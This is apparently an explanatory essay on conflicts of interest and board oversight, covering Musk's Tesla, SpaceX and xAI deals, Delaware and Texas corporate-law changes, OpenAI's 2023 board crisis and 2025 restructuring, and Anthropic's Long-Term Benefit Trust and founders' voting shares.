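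Social ties between directors and chief executives are common, and they seem to matter. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim, 2009) found that 87 percent of boards at the hundred largest American companies were independent by the usual definition, but only 62 percent still were when social ties to the chief executive, such as a shared university or home region, also counted against independence. Boards that passed both tests paid chief executives less and were quicker to replace them when results were poor.

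SpaceX's board classified five of its eight directors as independent before the listing. One of them, Luke Nosek, co-founded PayPal with Musk and held about 33 million SpaceX shares, worth roughly $4.6 billion at the expected listing value. Two others, Ira Ehrenpreis and Steve Jurvetson, are current or former Tesla directors. Nasdaq's rules allow all of these ties, but a Delaware judge would probably ask for more detail about them.

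Nasdaq also exempts "controlled companies", in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, from some of its rules. These companies don't need a majority of independent directors, or committees on pay and nominations made up only of independent directors, but they still need an independent audit committee. Musk held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes before the listing, according to its prospectus, and the company said it would use some of these exemptions. One of them allows Antonio Gracias, whose firm leases equipment to xAI, to sit on the pay committee.

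SpaceX also planned a policy requiring its audit committee to review any deal above $120,000 with an insider. Committee members with an interest in a deal would recuse themselves. The policy approves executives' and directors' pay in advance, so the committee would not review it. SpaceX was to adopt the policy only when it went public, months after the xAI merger.

### How a special committee works

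In a conflicted deal, a board can go further and set up a special committee. The resolution creating the committee must give it the power to refuse the deal, because a committee that can only comment on an offer has no leverage. The members choose their own bankers and lawyers, who should not depend on the conflicted person for future work. They meet without that person, ask for the company's forecasts and bargain over the price.

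Before the committee votes, it usually gets a fairness opinion, a letter in which an investment bank states that the price is fair from a financial point of view. The bank estimates a range of values from forecasts and the prices of similar companies, then checks whether the deal price falls within it. These ranges are often wide, managers normally supply the forecasts, and banks may earn most of their fee only if the deal closes. A fairness opinion is therefore a good check only against terrible prices. Some boards also make the deal depend on a vote of unaffiliated shareholders, those with no tie to the conflicted person.

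A committee can have all of this and still fail. In 2005 Southern Peru Copper, a listed company, bought the private mining company Minera México from Grupo México, Southern Peru's controlling shareholder. Grupo México wanted Southern Peru shares worth about $3.1 billion in exchange. A special committee hired a bank, whose early figures put Minera's value far below that. Instead of refusing, the committee and its bank found reasons to value Southern Peru's shares below their market price, which made the exchange look even. In 2011 a Delaware judge, Leo Strine, found that the committee had behaved as if it had to make the deal work. He ordered Grupo México to pay Southern Peru about $2 billion, including interest.

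A failed deal is the clearest sign that a committee has real power. By that standard, the committees at Tesla and SpaceX did their job when the merger talks failed in 2026.

### SolarCity and entire fairness

If a shareholder shows that a controlling shareholder stood on both sides of a deal and nobody independent properly approved it, a Delaware court applies the entire fairness standard, under which the defendants must prove that the deal was fair. Judges assess the process by looking at who proposed the deal, how the parties negotiated and what they told the board and shareholders. They weigh process and price together, so defendants don't automatically lose because the process was bad.

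Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity is the best-known example. SolarCity installed solar panels and was running short of cash. Two of Musk's cousins had founded it, and Musk was its chairman and owned about 22 percent of each company. Tesla's board did not form a special committee. Musk pressed the directors to consider the purchase and discussed it with Tesla's bankers. But Robyn Denholm, a director with no stake in SolarCity, led the negotiations, and Tesla lowered its offer after its advisers examined SolarCity's finances. Most unaffiliated shareholders who voted approved the deal, which was worth about $2.1 billion when it closed.

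Shareholders sued. The other directors settled for $60 million, which insurers paid, and Musk went to trial. In 2022 Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights ruled that Musk had been more involved than a conflicted director should be, but had proved that the price was fair. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2023.

Reviewing the price of a deal addresses some conflicts better than others. Musk owned about 22% of both Tesla and SolarCity, so he had almost nothing to gain from a high price. Each extra dollar Tesla paid cost him 22 cents as a Tesla shareholder and earned him 22 cents as a SolarCity shareholder. But he had a lot to gain from Tesla buying SolarCity at all, because SolarCity's collapse would have wiped out his investment and damaged his reputation. Directors needed to ask whether Tesla should own a solar company. If directors don't ask that question, a court that reviews the price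 years later can only partly make up for the omission.

### Musk's 2018 pay award

In January 2018 Tesla's board approved an award of stock options to Elon Musk in 12 parts. Each part gave him options to buy 1 percent of the company once Tesla reached two targets, one for market value, ranging from $100 billion to $650 billion, and one for revenue or profit. Musk and his brother Kimbal, also a director, recused themselves from the meeting. The six directors present all voted for the award, and 73 percent of the votes cast by other shareholders later supported it.

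In *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al* (2024), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, found that the independent board, recusal and shareholder vote behind Musk's pay award at Tesla had been mostly nominal. Musk held only 21.9 percent of the votes, but she ruled that he had controlled this decision. He had sped up and slowed down the talks as he liked, and she found no evidence that the directors had bargained with him over the size of the award. They also had not compared it with other chief executives' pay. They argued that no comparable company existed, but she replied that such an unusual award made a comparison more necessary.

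She also found that Tesla had not told shareholders about the directors' ties to Musk or the flaws in the process, so she gave the vote little weight. To defend the price, the defendants said the award kept Musk motivated, but she pointed out that the shares he already owned gained him more than $10 billion from every $50 billion increase in Tesla's value. She cancelled the whole award. Tesla held a second vote in June 2024, with her opinion attached to the voting papers, and the holders of most unaffiliated shares again supported the award, but she refused to change her ruling.

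In *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation and restored Musk's options. Musk had reached every target, and the justices held that cancelling the award would leave him unpaid for six years of work. The rise in the value of shares he already owned could not replace that pay, because Tesla had not promised it in return for the work. They also held that McCormick was wrong to expect the defendants to propose a smaller award, because the shareholder had to prove what remedy was possible.

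The opinion leaves open whether Musk and the directors did anything wrong. The justices wrote that they "have varying views on the liability determination" and decided the case on the narrower ground of remedy. They neither upheld nor overturned McCormick's findings that Musk controlled the process and that the award was unfair, and they did not decide whether the second vote could have rescued the award. They granted the shareholder $1 in damages, which the opinion describes as a way of declaring that someone has infringed a right, although they had not agreed that anyone had.

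Lawyers can therefore describe the same ruling very differently. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Tesla CEO Compensation Plan* (2025), a note from one of Tesla's own law firms, says that shareholders "had ratified" the package. They did vote for it, but McCormick held that the vote had no legal effect, and the Supreme Court did not rule on that. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Ruling Mollifies Controllers, Shields Chancery* (2026) argues that the findings about Musk's control remain intact. This is closer to the text, although findings are weaker as precedent when a higher court has pointedly declined to endorse them.

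The justices noted that the shareholder had dropped a request to cancel only the first three parts of the award, and had never asked for damages equivalent to cancellation or for Musk to hand over his gains. A future plaintiff will presumably ask for all of these. The fee for the shareholder's lawyers fell from $345 million to four times their normal charges, a total the defendants had put at no more than $54.5 million.

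### New rules in Delaware and Texas

Delaware had changed the law before the Supreme Court ruled. Musk had moved Tesla to Texas after losing in McCormick's court, and other companies were thinking of leaving. In March 2025 Delaware amended section 144 of its corporation statute. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) describes the change as widely seen as an attempt to win companies back.

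The amendment creates safe harbours, which are procedures that protect a conflicted deal from damages and from court orders to undo it. A deal with a controlling shareholder now qualifies if a committee of at least two disinterested directors, with power to negotiate and reject it, approves it in good faith. It also qualifies if a majority of the votes cast by informed, disinterested shareholders support it. Buyouts that take a company private still need both approvals. In a 2024 case about Match Group, the Supreme Court had required both for every deal with a controlling shareholder to avoid entire fairness review.

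The amendment's definitions of a controlling shareholder and a disinterested director may matter more than its procedures. A controlling shareholder must now have a majority of the votes, the right to elect a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes combined with power over management. Musk's 21.9 percent of Tesla would not have been enough. Courts must also presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found them independent under the exchange's rules and they have no direct part in the deal. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with substantial, specific facts, so courts now give much more weight to Nasdaq's independence criteria and probably less to directors' friendships.

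A shareholder suing over a deal between the power company Clearway Energy and its controlling shareholder argued that the amendment was unconstitutional because it stripped the Court of Chancery of its power to do justice in such cases and wiped out existing claims. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) reports that the decision was unanimous and credits the legislature with restoring predictability. Boards need to know in advance which procedure will protect them, but the old rule also gave a controlling shareholder a reason to accept both a committee and a vote, and now either one is usually enough.

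Since May 2025, Texas has also let listed companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake of up to 3 percent before they can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit against directors on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted the full 3 percent almost immediately, which amounts to $30 billion in shares for every $1 trillion of market value. Richard Tornetta, who brought the case over the 2018 award, owned nine shares, worth about $3,000 when the board approved it.

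Lawyers do recruit shareholders with tiny stakes to bring cases mainly for the fees, and supporters of the threshold say it stops this. But apart from Musk, the only holders above 3 percent of Tesla are likely to be giant fund managers, which rarely sue the companies they invest in. Smaller investors can try to pool their shares, but few groups could reach $30 billion. The threshold effectively removes the threat of a derivative suit at a company as large as Tesla.

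### Tesla, xAI and SpaceX

Musk's AI deals show how these rules work when one person has a large stake in every company involved. He founded xAI in 2023 while running Tesla, which he had long described to investors as an AI company. In January 2024 he wrote that he would rather build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25 percent of its votes. That June, CNBC reported that he had told the chipmaker Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of AI chips meant for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to plug them in.

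Three groups of Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware in the spring of 2024, claiming among other things that Musk had taken an opportunity that belonged to Tesla, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Tesla's Texas Forum Bylaw*. The president of a candy company lost his Pepsi shares in 1939 on the same legal theory. A court would ask whether Tesla could have afforded to build xAI's business, whether that business was close to Tesla's, and whether Musk's choice put him in conflict with his duties. Musk says some of the researchers he wanted would work only on general AI and would not have joined a car company. On the day the last group sued, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company to Texas and adopted a bylaw that sends derivative suits to Texas courts.

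In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on a non-binding proposal for the board to invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Tesla's rules count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with about 43 percent support.

In January 2026 the board went ahead anyway, and Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI, saying it was paying the same price as other investors in the round. The board had no obligation to follow an advisory vote, and more shareholders had voted yes than no. Still, the directors had asked shareholders for their opinion on a deal with the company's own chief executive and had not won a majority.

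Tesla also sells to xAI, which bought $506 million of its goods and services in 2025 and another $303 million in the first four months of 2026, according to SpaceX's prospectus. The prospectus states that SpaceX's own, much smaller purchases from Tesla were on terms at least as good as an unrelated company would offer, but it makes no such statement about xAI's purchases.

SpaceX bought xAI less than three weeks after Tesla agreed to invest. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026), Morgan Stanley bankers worked for both sides and estimated that SpaceX could be worth up to $1.26 trillion and xAI up to $294 billion. The two boards then settled on $1 trillion and $250 billion as of 30 January. The companies signed the next day and closed the deal on 2 February. Morgan Stanley did not give a fairness opinion, which is less unusual when both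 companies are private.

The D&O Diary (2026), a publication on directors' liability, points out that if either SpaceX or xAI had been listed, the deal would normally have involved a special committee, separate advisers, fairness opinions and a shareholder vote. Because both were private, Musk could agree the price first and tell investors afterwards. Delaware's rules did not apply because SpaceX was incorporated in Texas and xAI in Nevada. Nevada generally holds directors liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of law.

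In April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the three Delaware suits, including the claim over xAI. She held that Tesla's shareholders had chosen Texas and that enforcing their choice was fair. The plaintiffs had followed the bylaw in force when they sued, but Foley & Lardner notes that Tesla had already announced the new one, and that David did not accept that shareholders have a permanent right to a particular court. McCormick had reassigned the case by drawing Scrabble tiles from a bag after Musk's and Tesla's lawyers accused her of bias, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026).

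Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026) reports that the investors appealed in May. The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled by early December. So three years after Musk founded xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, no court has considered whether the opportunity belonged to Tesla.

### Who gained from the merger price

xAI was valued at $250 billion of the combined company's $1.25 trillion, so its shareholders received 20 percent of the combined company. If SpaceX was worth $1 trillion but xAI was worth only $150 billion, the combined company would be worth $1.15 trillion, and a fair share for xAI's shareholders would be 150 ÷ 1,150, or 13 percent. Their 20 percent would be worth $230 billion, so about $80 billion would have moved to them from SpaceX's shareholders.

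Forbes estimated at the time that Musk owned about 49 percent of xAI and 42 percent of SpaceX. He therefore received 49 percent of the $80 billion and paid 42 percent of it, for a net gain of 7 percent, or about $5.6 billion.

| If xAI was really worth | Fair share for xAI's holders | Value moved | Musk's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150bn | 13% | $80bn to xAI's holders | +$5.6bn |
| $250bn | 20% | None | 0 |
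| $350bn | 26% | $80bn to SpaceX's holders | −$5.6bn |

In the first case, SpaceX's other shareholders lost about $46 billion, more than eight times what Musk gained. His financial stake in the price was small relative to his fortune, so it may not have influenced him much. But this also meant he had little to lose from a badly wrong price, so SpaceX's other shareholders could not rely on his self-interest to protect them. As with SolarCity, he had a stronger interest in the merger happening, because xAI needed a great deal of money and SpaceX was about to raise it from the public.

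The price has a reasonable defence. SpaceX had recently aimed for a valuation of $800 billion in a share sale, and xAI's January funding round reportedly valued it at about $230 billion. Those figures would have given xAI's holders 22 percent of the combined company, so SpaceX's holders did slightly better than the valuations implied. The comparison is imperfect because the investors in xAI's round included Tesla and Gracias's firm, both of which have close ties to Musk.

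Investors on both sides have also made money. SpaceX expected to list at $1.75 trillion, 40 percent above the merger value. At that price, Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI, by then converted into about 19 million SpaceX shares, was worth roughly $2.7 billion. To Vima quotes Ross Gerber, a longtime investor in Musk's companies, as saying that people who invest with Musk know what they are getting and can leave if they don't like it. Even the banks that lent money for Musk's purchase of Twitter eventually got it back with interest.

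A profit doesn't prove that the split was fair. SpaceX's original holders kept 80 percent, worth $1.4 trillion at the expected listing value. With 87 percent, they would have had about $120 billion more. Some of them thought at the time that xAI's investors received too much. Steve Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, said it was very hard to know how accurate the valuations were when neither company was public.

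Most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March, and Musk wrote in March that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds and owns no SpaceX shares, complained that the prospectus mentioned neither fact and asked whether SpaceX had checked if xAI's assets had lost value. The departures are weak evidence that the price was wrong, because they came after the boards set it. They are more useful for showing why a buyer's directors should request their own adviser, who might have asked how many founders planned to stay.

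### Do independent boards do better?

Researchers have struggled to find a general benefit from independent directors. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black studied 934 large American companies. Companies that did badly tended to add independent directors, but they did not do better afterwards.

Investors nevertheless seem to value these directors. In *The Value of Independent Directors*, Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen (2010) studied the sudden deaths of independent directors, which companies can't plan. Share prices fell by 0.85 percent on average, and the size of the fall depended on how independent the director really was.

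The most useful explanation comes from *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, 2010). After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, new rules forced many American companies to add outside directors. The paper used the number of analysts following each company, and the accuracy and consistency of their profit forecasts, to estimate how hard the company was for an outsider to understand. Outside directors improved results where information was easy to get and worsened them where it was hard to get. The two effects roughly cancel out, which would explain why studies of all companies together find so little effect.

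AI developers probably belong in the group of companies that outsiders find hard to assess. An outsider can check the price of an office lease in an afternoon, but may need months to judge whether a new model is dangerous or whether data centres in orbit will work. Independent directors at these companies need their own technical staff more than they need another former executive on the board. The study does not justify letting insiders decide alone, because it measured companies' performance, and the insiders who know the most about a project may also have the largest stake in it.

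### Fair deals that still harm the public

Suppose a tough special committee at SpaceX had bargained xAI's holders down from 20 percent to 13 percent. SpaceX's investors would have kept some $80 billion, but the public would have faced the same risk from xAI's models. Courts reviewing a deal for entire fairness examine whether the company paid too much. The standard gives them no way to examine whether a company and its controlling shareholder have agreed, on fair terms, to do something dangerous to other people.

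Shareholders can sue over safety under the duty of oversight, but only for harm to the company. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a Delaware judge let shareholders pursue claims that the directors had failed to monitor safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety, which may have made passengers a little safer. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the victims' families had to bring their own claims against the company.

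## Boards controlled by a nonprofit or a trust

When every director stands to gain from a risky release, recusing some of them doesn't help. A company can instead let people with no financial stake in the company choose the directors. OpenAI gave this power to a nonprofit, and Anthropic gave most of it to a trust. Like the director on a fixed fee in the worked example, a trustee with no shares would gain nothing by approving a dangerous release.

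Control by a nonprofit or a trust leaves everyone else's financial interests in place. Employees still own shares, suppliers still have contracts and investors still want a return, and all of them can put pressure on the people in charge. Those people can also make mistakes, and most of the harm from their mistakes falls on others.

### The firing of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company that raised money and sold ChatGPT. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a robotics entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

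On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman's lack of candour had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

In an article written soon afterwards, Foley & Lardner saw no sign that any director stood to gain at the company's expense. D'Angelo did have a possible conflict through Quora, whose app Poe let people build their own chatbots. OpenAI had announced a similar product 11 days before the vote. No evidence has emerged that this influenced him, and he was the only one of the four to keep his seat.

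OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. Many employees had been looking forward to the sale because employees of a private company can rarely sell their shares. If the sale had totaled $1 billion, split evenly among about 770 employees, each would have received $1.3 million.

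Microsoft heard about the firing minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. The offer was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its technology. More than 90 percent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. According to the letter, the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on it.

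The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened and published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, rather than from worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond.

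OpenAI has never published the full report of the review, which Taylor and Summers oversaw. They had played no part in the original dispute, but they owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that the old board was right to fire him would have been very awkward for them. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI published the summary.

### What the witnesses added in 2026

Several of the participants testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. AP reports that Toner described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She said the process started when Sutskever confided his own concerns. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He said he later signed the letter supporting Altman because he was trying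 to save the company from destruction.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was also on both sides. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in his memo had come from her. The board made her interim chief executive, and she then joined the staff revolt. In texts from those days that were included in the trial evidence, Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Musk's lawyer suggested in a question to Altman that Murati had accused him of dishonesty, although KTVU reports that the judge told jurors not to treat lawyers' questions as facts. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings.

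This testimony makes it harder to dismiss the board's complaint as invented, since two of the company's most senior executives had supplied the evidence for it. It also makes the board look less prepared, because the directors had apparently not made sure that either executive would support the decision for even a week.

One view is that the board had a serious complaint and handled it badly. Foley & Lardner notes that the directors left Brockman out of their deliberations, went through two interim chief executives in quick succession and seem to have taken little or no outside advice. They also said so little that Altman's supporters could give their own account of events. The directors might have won if they had spoken to Microsoft first, shown the staff some of their evidence and found a successor who was willing to stay.

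The other view is that the directors had the right to fire Altman but not the power. Better preparation would not have changed who owned the shares or supplied the computing. Sutskever's testimony supports this view, because the reason he gave for changing sides was the danger to the company, not a better opinion of Altman. Foley & Lardner itself advises clients not to confuse legal control with actual power.

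The firm also doubts that the law allowed the directors to put humanity ahead of the investors and employees. But OpenAI had told investors that its mission took precedence over profit, and that they would be wise to think of their investment as a donation. The investors and employees had accepted those terms on paper, but they fought the board the first time it did something that could cost them a lot of money.

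Both views are probably right, but they suggest different remedies. More experienced directors would help with the first problem. For the second, a nonprofit would need some leverage over employees who can leave, such as a computing contract that bars the supplier from hiring them during a dispute. Employees would object, with some reason, because the freedom to leave also protects them from a bad board.

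### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that paid for work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were obstacles to the plan. Delaware's attorney general oversees charities incorporated there, as OpenAI is, and California's oversees charities that operate there. They allowed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025, after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions.

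*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and campaigners who had opposed the original plan, sets out the main terms. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' returns. On everything else, they balance interests as the directors of any public benefit corporation do. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove all the company's directors, and one of its committees can halt a release.

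The attorneys general also gave themselves ways to check on OpenAI. Senior executives must be available to meet with their offices every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights, and the attorneys general can hire experts to examine it at OpenAI's expense. Altman can't sit on the company's audit, pay or nominating committees.

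The Foundation gave up a lot in return. It used to control the whole business and would have governed AGI, which OpenAI's licence to Microsoft excluded. Now the company can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032. OpenAI also removed the caps on investors' profits, which would have sent anything above a certain return to the nonprofit. In 80,000 Hours' podcast *OpenAI*, recorded in November 2025, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer called the outcome better than the December plan but a bad deal compared with what OpenAI should have been. Whitmer also co-wrote the Not For Private Gain statement, so the two assessments are not independent.

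The new structure gives the Foundation a large interest in the company's success. It received 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. On the October 2025 figures, a tenfold rise would make OpenAI worth $5 trillion. In the worked example, a 26 percent owner would expect to gain $9.1 billion from the release. The money would go to charity rather than to the directors, and a three-month delay hardly matters over 15 years. Still, a director who wants to fund medical research now has an honest reason to favour growth. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the right to extra shares could bias decisions about releases.

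Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, holders of about 67 of the remaining 74 percent would have to vote for it. Microsoft, with 27 percent, could then block the removal by withholding its votes. The Foundation would appoint the replacements for any directors removed, so shareholders can put pressure on a director they dislike but can't take over the board.

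### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. These directors oversee decisions they help make. As Foundation directors they owe loyalty to the charitable mission, but as company directors they must also consider shareholders, except on safety and security. The attorneys general require them to attend annual training on their duties, which seems a weak safeguard because training about bias had little effect in the bargaining experiments.

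Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors come to care mainly about the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them will not hold them accountable, since they will be supervising themselves. The power would then mostly protect them from large shareholders. In early 2025, OpenAI reportedly considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights, partly to fend off a takeover bid by Musk.

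One argument for the overlap is that a separate Foundation board would know less about the company, a problem the directors who fired Altman in 2023 had. It is harder to withhold information from people who attend both sets of meetings. But they are also more likely to see a proposal the way managers do.

Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who is not on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards, so neither counted towards this requirement. Dina (2026) interprets the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

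Vélez and Vince have knowledge of finance and regulation that OpenAI needs. Neither specializes in AI safety, where the Foundation has its strongest powers. Both of their banks have been OpenAI customers, but a customer doesn't necessarily want risky releases, and the payments are probably small for companies of that size. OpenAI's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

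Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, arguing that they had turned a charity he paid for into a business that enriched them. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman. Shortly before the trial, he said that any damages, which his lawyers had put at around $150 billion, should go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

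On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were two to three years, depending on the claim, and he had filed the federal case in August 2024. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims on that ground, and Musk said he would appeal.

So the court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust, whether Altman had been honest with the old board, or whether the new structure serves the mission. Altman's side answered the claims with testimony that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts, that he had wanted a for-profit company under his own control, and that the nonprofit now has around $200 billion in assets.

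The ruling shows how hard it is to challenge an institution that changes gradually. Musk testified that he hadn't sued in 2018 because nobody had yet breached the trust, and that expecting a breach wasn't the same as a breach occurring. Donors have little to complain about early on, but if they wait, they may miss the deadline to sue. Musk also ran a competitor, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives. Timing and motive are less of a problem for the attorneys general. They were not parties to the case, and the verdict doesn't stop them from enforcing their conditions.

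### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis. The trust has the same purpose as the company and no named beneficiaries. Its power over the board comes from a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have chosen their successors since. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that they do this by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Self-selection protects the trust from managers who want friendlier trustees, but it also lets trustees with a shared blind spot keep appointing people who have it too.

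Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the current chair and the only original trustee left. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the others as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic listed its shares.

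Trustees may not hold Anthropic stock directly, which also rules out paying them in shares. The rule allows indirect holdings, which matters more now that Anthropic is a listed company, because a trustee's pension fund may well own some shares. That interest would normally be small. The rule doesn't cover the directors the trustees choose.

Trustees can have conflicts of interest even if they own no stock in the company. Jason Matheny, an original trustee and the head of the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's work on AI policy. RAND advises governments on rules that Anthropic might have to follow, so he could have faced suspicion from either side. The trust lost its best-known technical specialist the following April, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Anthropic's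 Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post written soon afterwards, criticised the trust for replacing neither of them.

The trust was also slow to use its main power, electing directors. It elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, followed in early 2026. From 14 April, directors elected by the trust held four of the seven seats. Kreps resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an anonymous post, presumes that he had a conflict of interest.

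His seat was still empty in early October, so the trust's directors held three of the six filled seats. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. Formally, the trust controlled the board, but for about five months its directors could not have outvoted the managers if the other three directors had voted together. There is no sign that the board split this way.

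None of these directors made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the trust in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as a good governance body rather than a safety body. That may be deliberate, since people who have run large organisations know how to question managers. But they will need help to decide whether a test result is alarming.

Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major steps, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a change in majority ownership. The trustees can also advise the company, and Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from them. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they learned that a release was dangerous, they would have to persuade the board or replace some of its members, perhaps within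 days.

### The founders' vote

The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote through a single Class F share, which in effect lets them choose the three directors that the trust doesn't. Issuing more stock can't dilute the share. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

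The seven founders together own about 10 percent of Anthropic. If they keep their pledges to give away 80 percent of their wealth, they will own about 2 percent but still have 50.1 percent of the vote. They would then bear a much smaller share of the loss from their mistakes. Giving shares to charity also doesn't always give away their votes. Rijo found that two irrevocable agreements among the filing's exhibits let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities.

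Anthropic's staff also received their own class of voting shares, Class E. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Anthropic states in its filing that these shares carry votes only on limited matters and have no economic rights. Employees who leave for a rival lose their shares.

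The limited matters may be important. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's lawyers explained that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers, as a safeguard for investors. They said the required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and the company's commitment mattered more. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

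If he is right, the people who can overrule the trustees have the most to gain from the company's growth. The employees also know more about the models than outside investors do, and many joined because of the safety mission, so they might defend the trust against the founders. But OpenAI's employees had also joined an organization with a mission, and in 2023 they sided with the chief executive.

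### Should investors be able to end this control?

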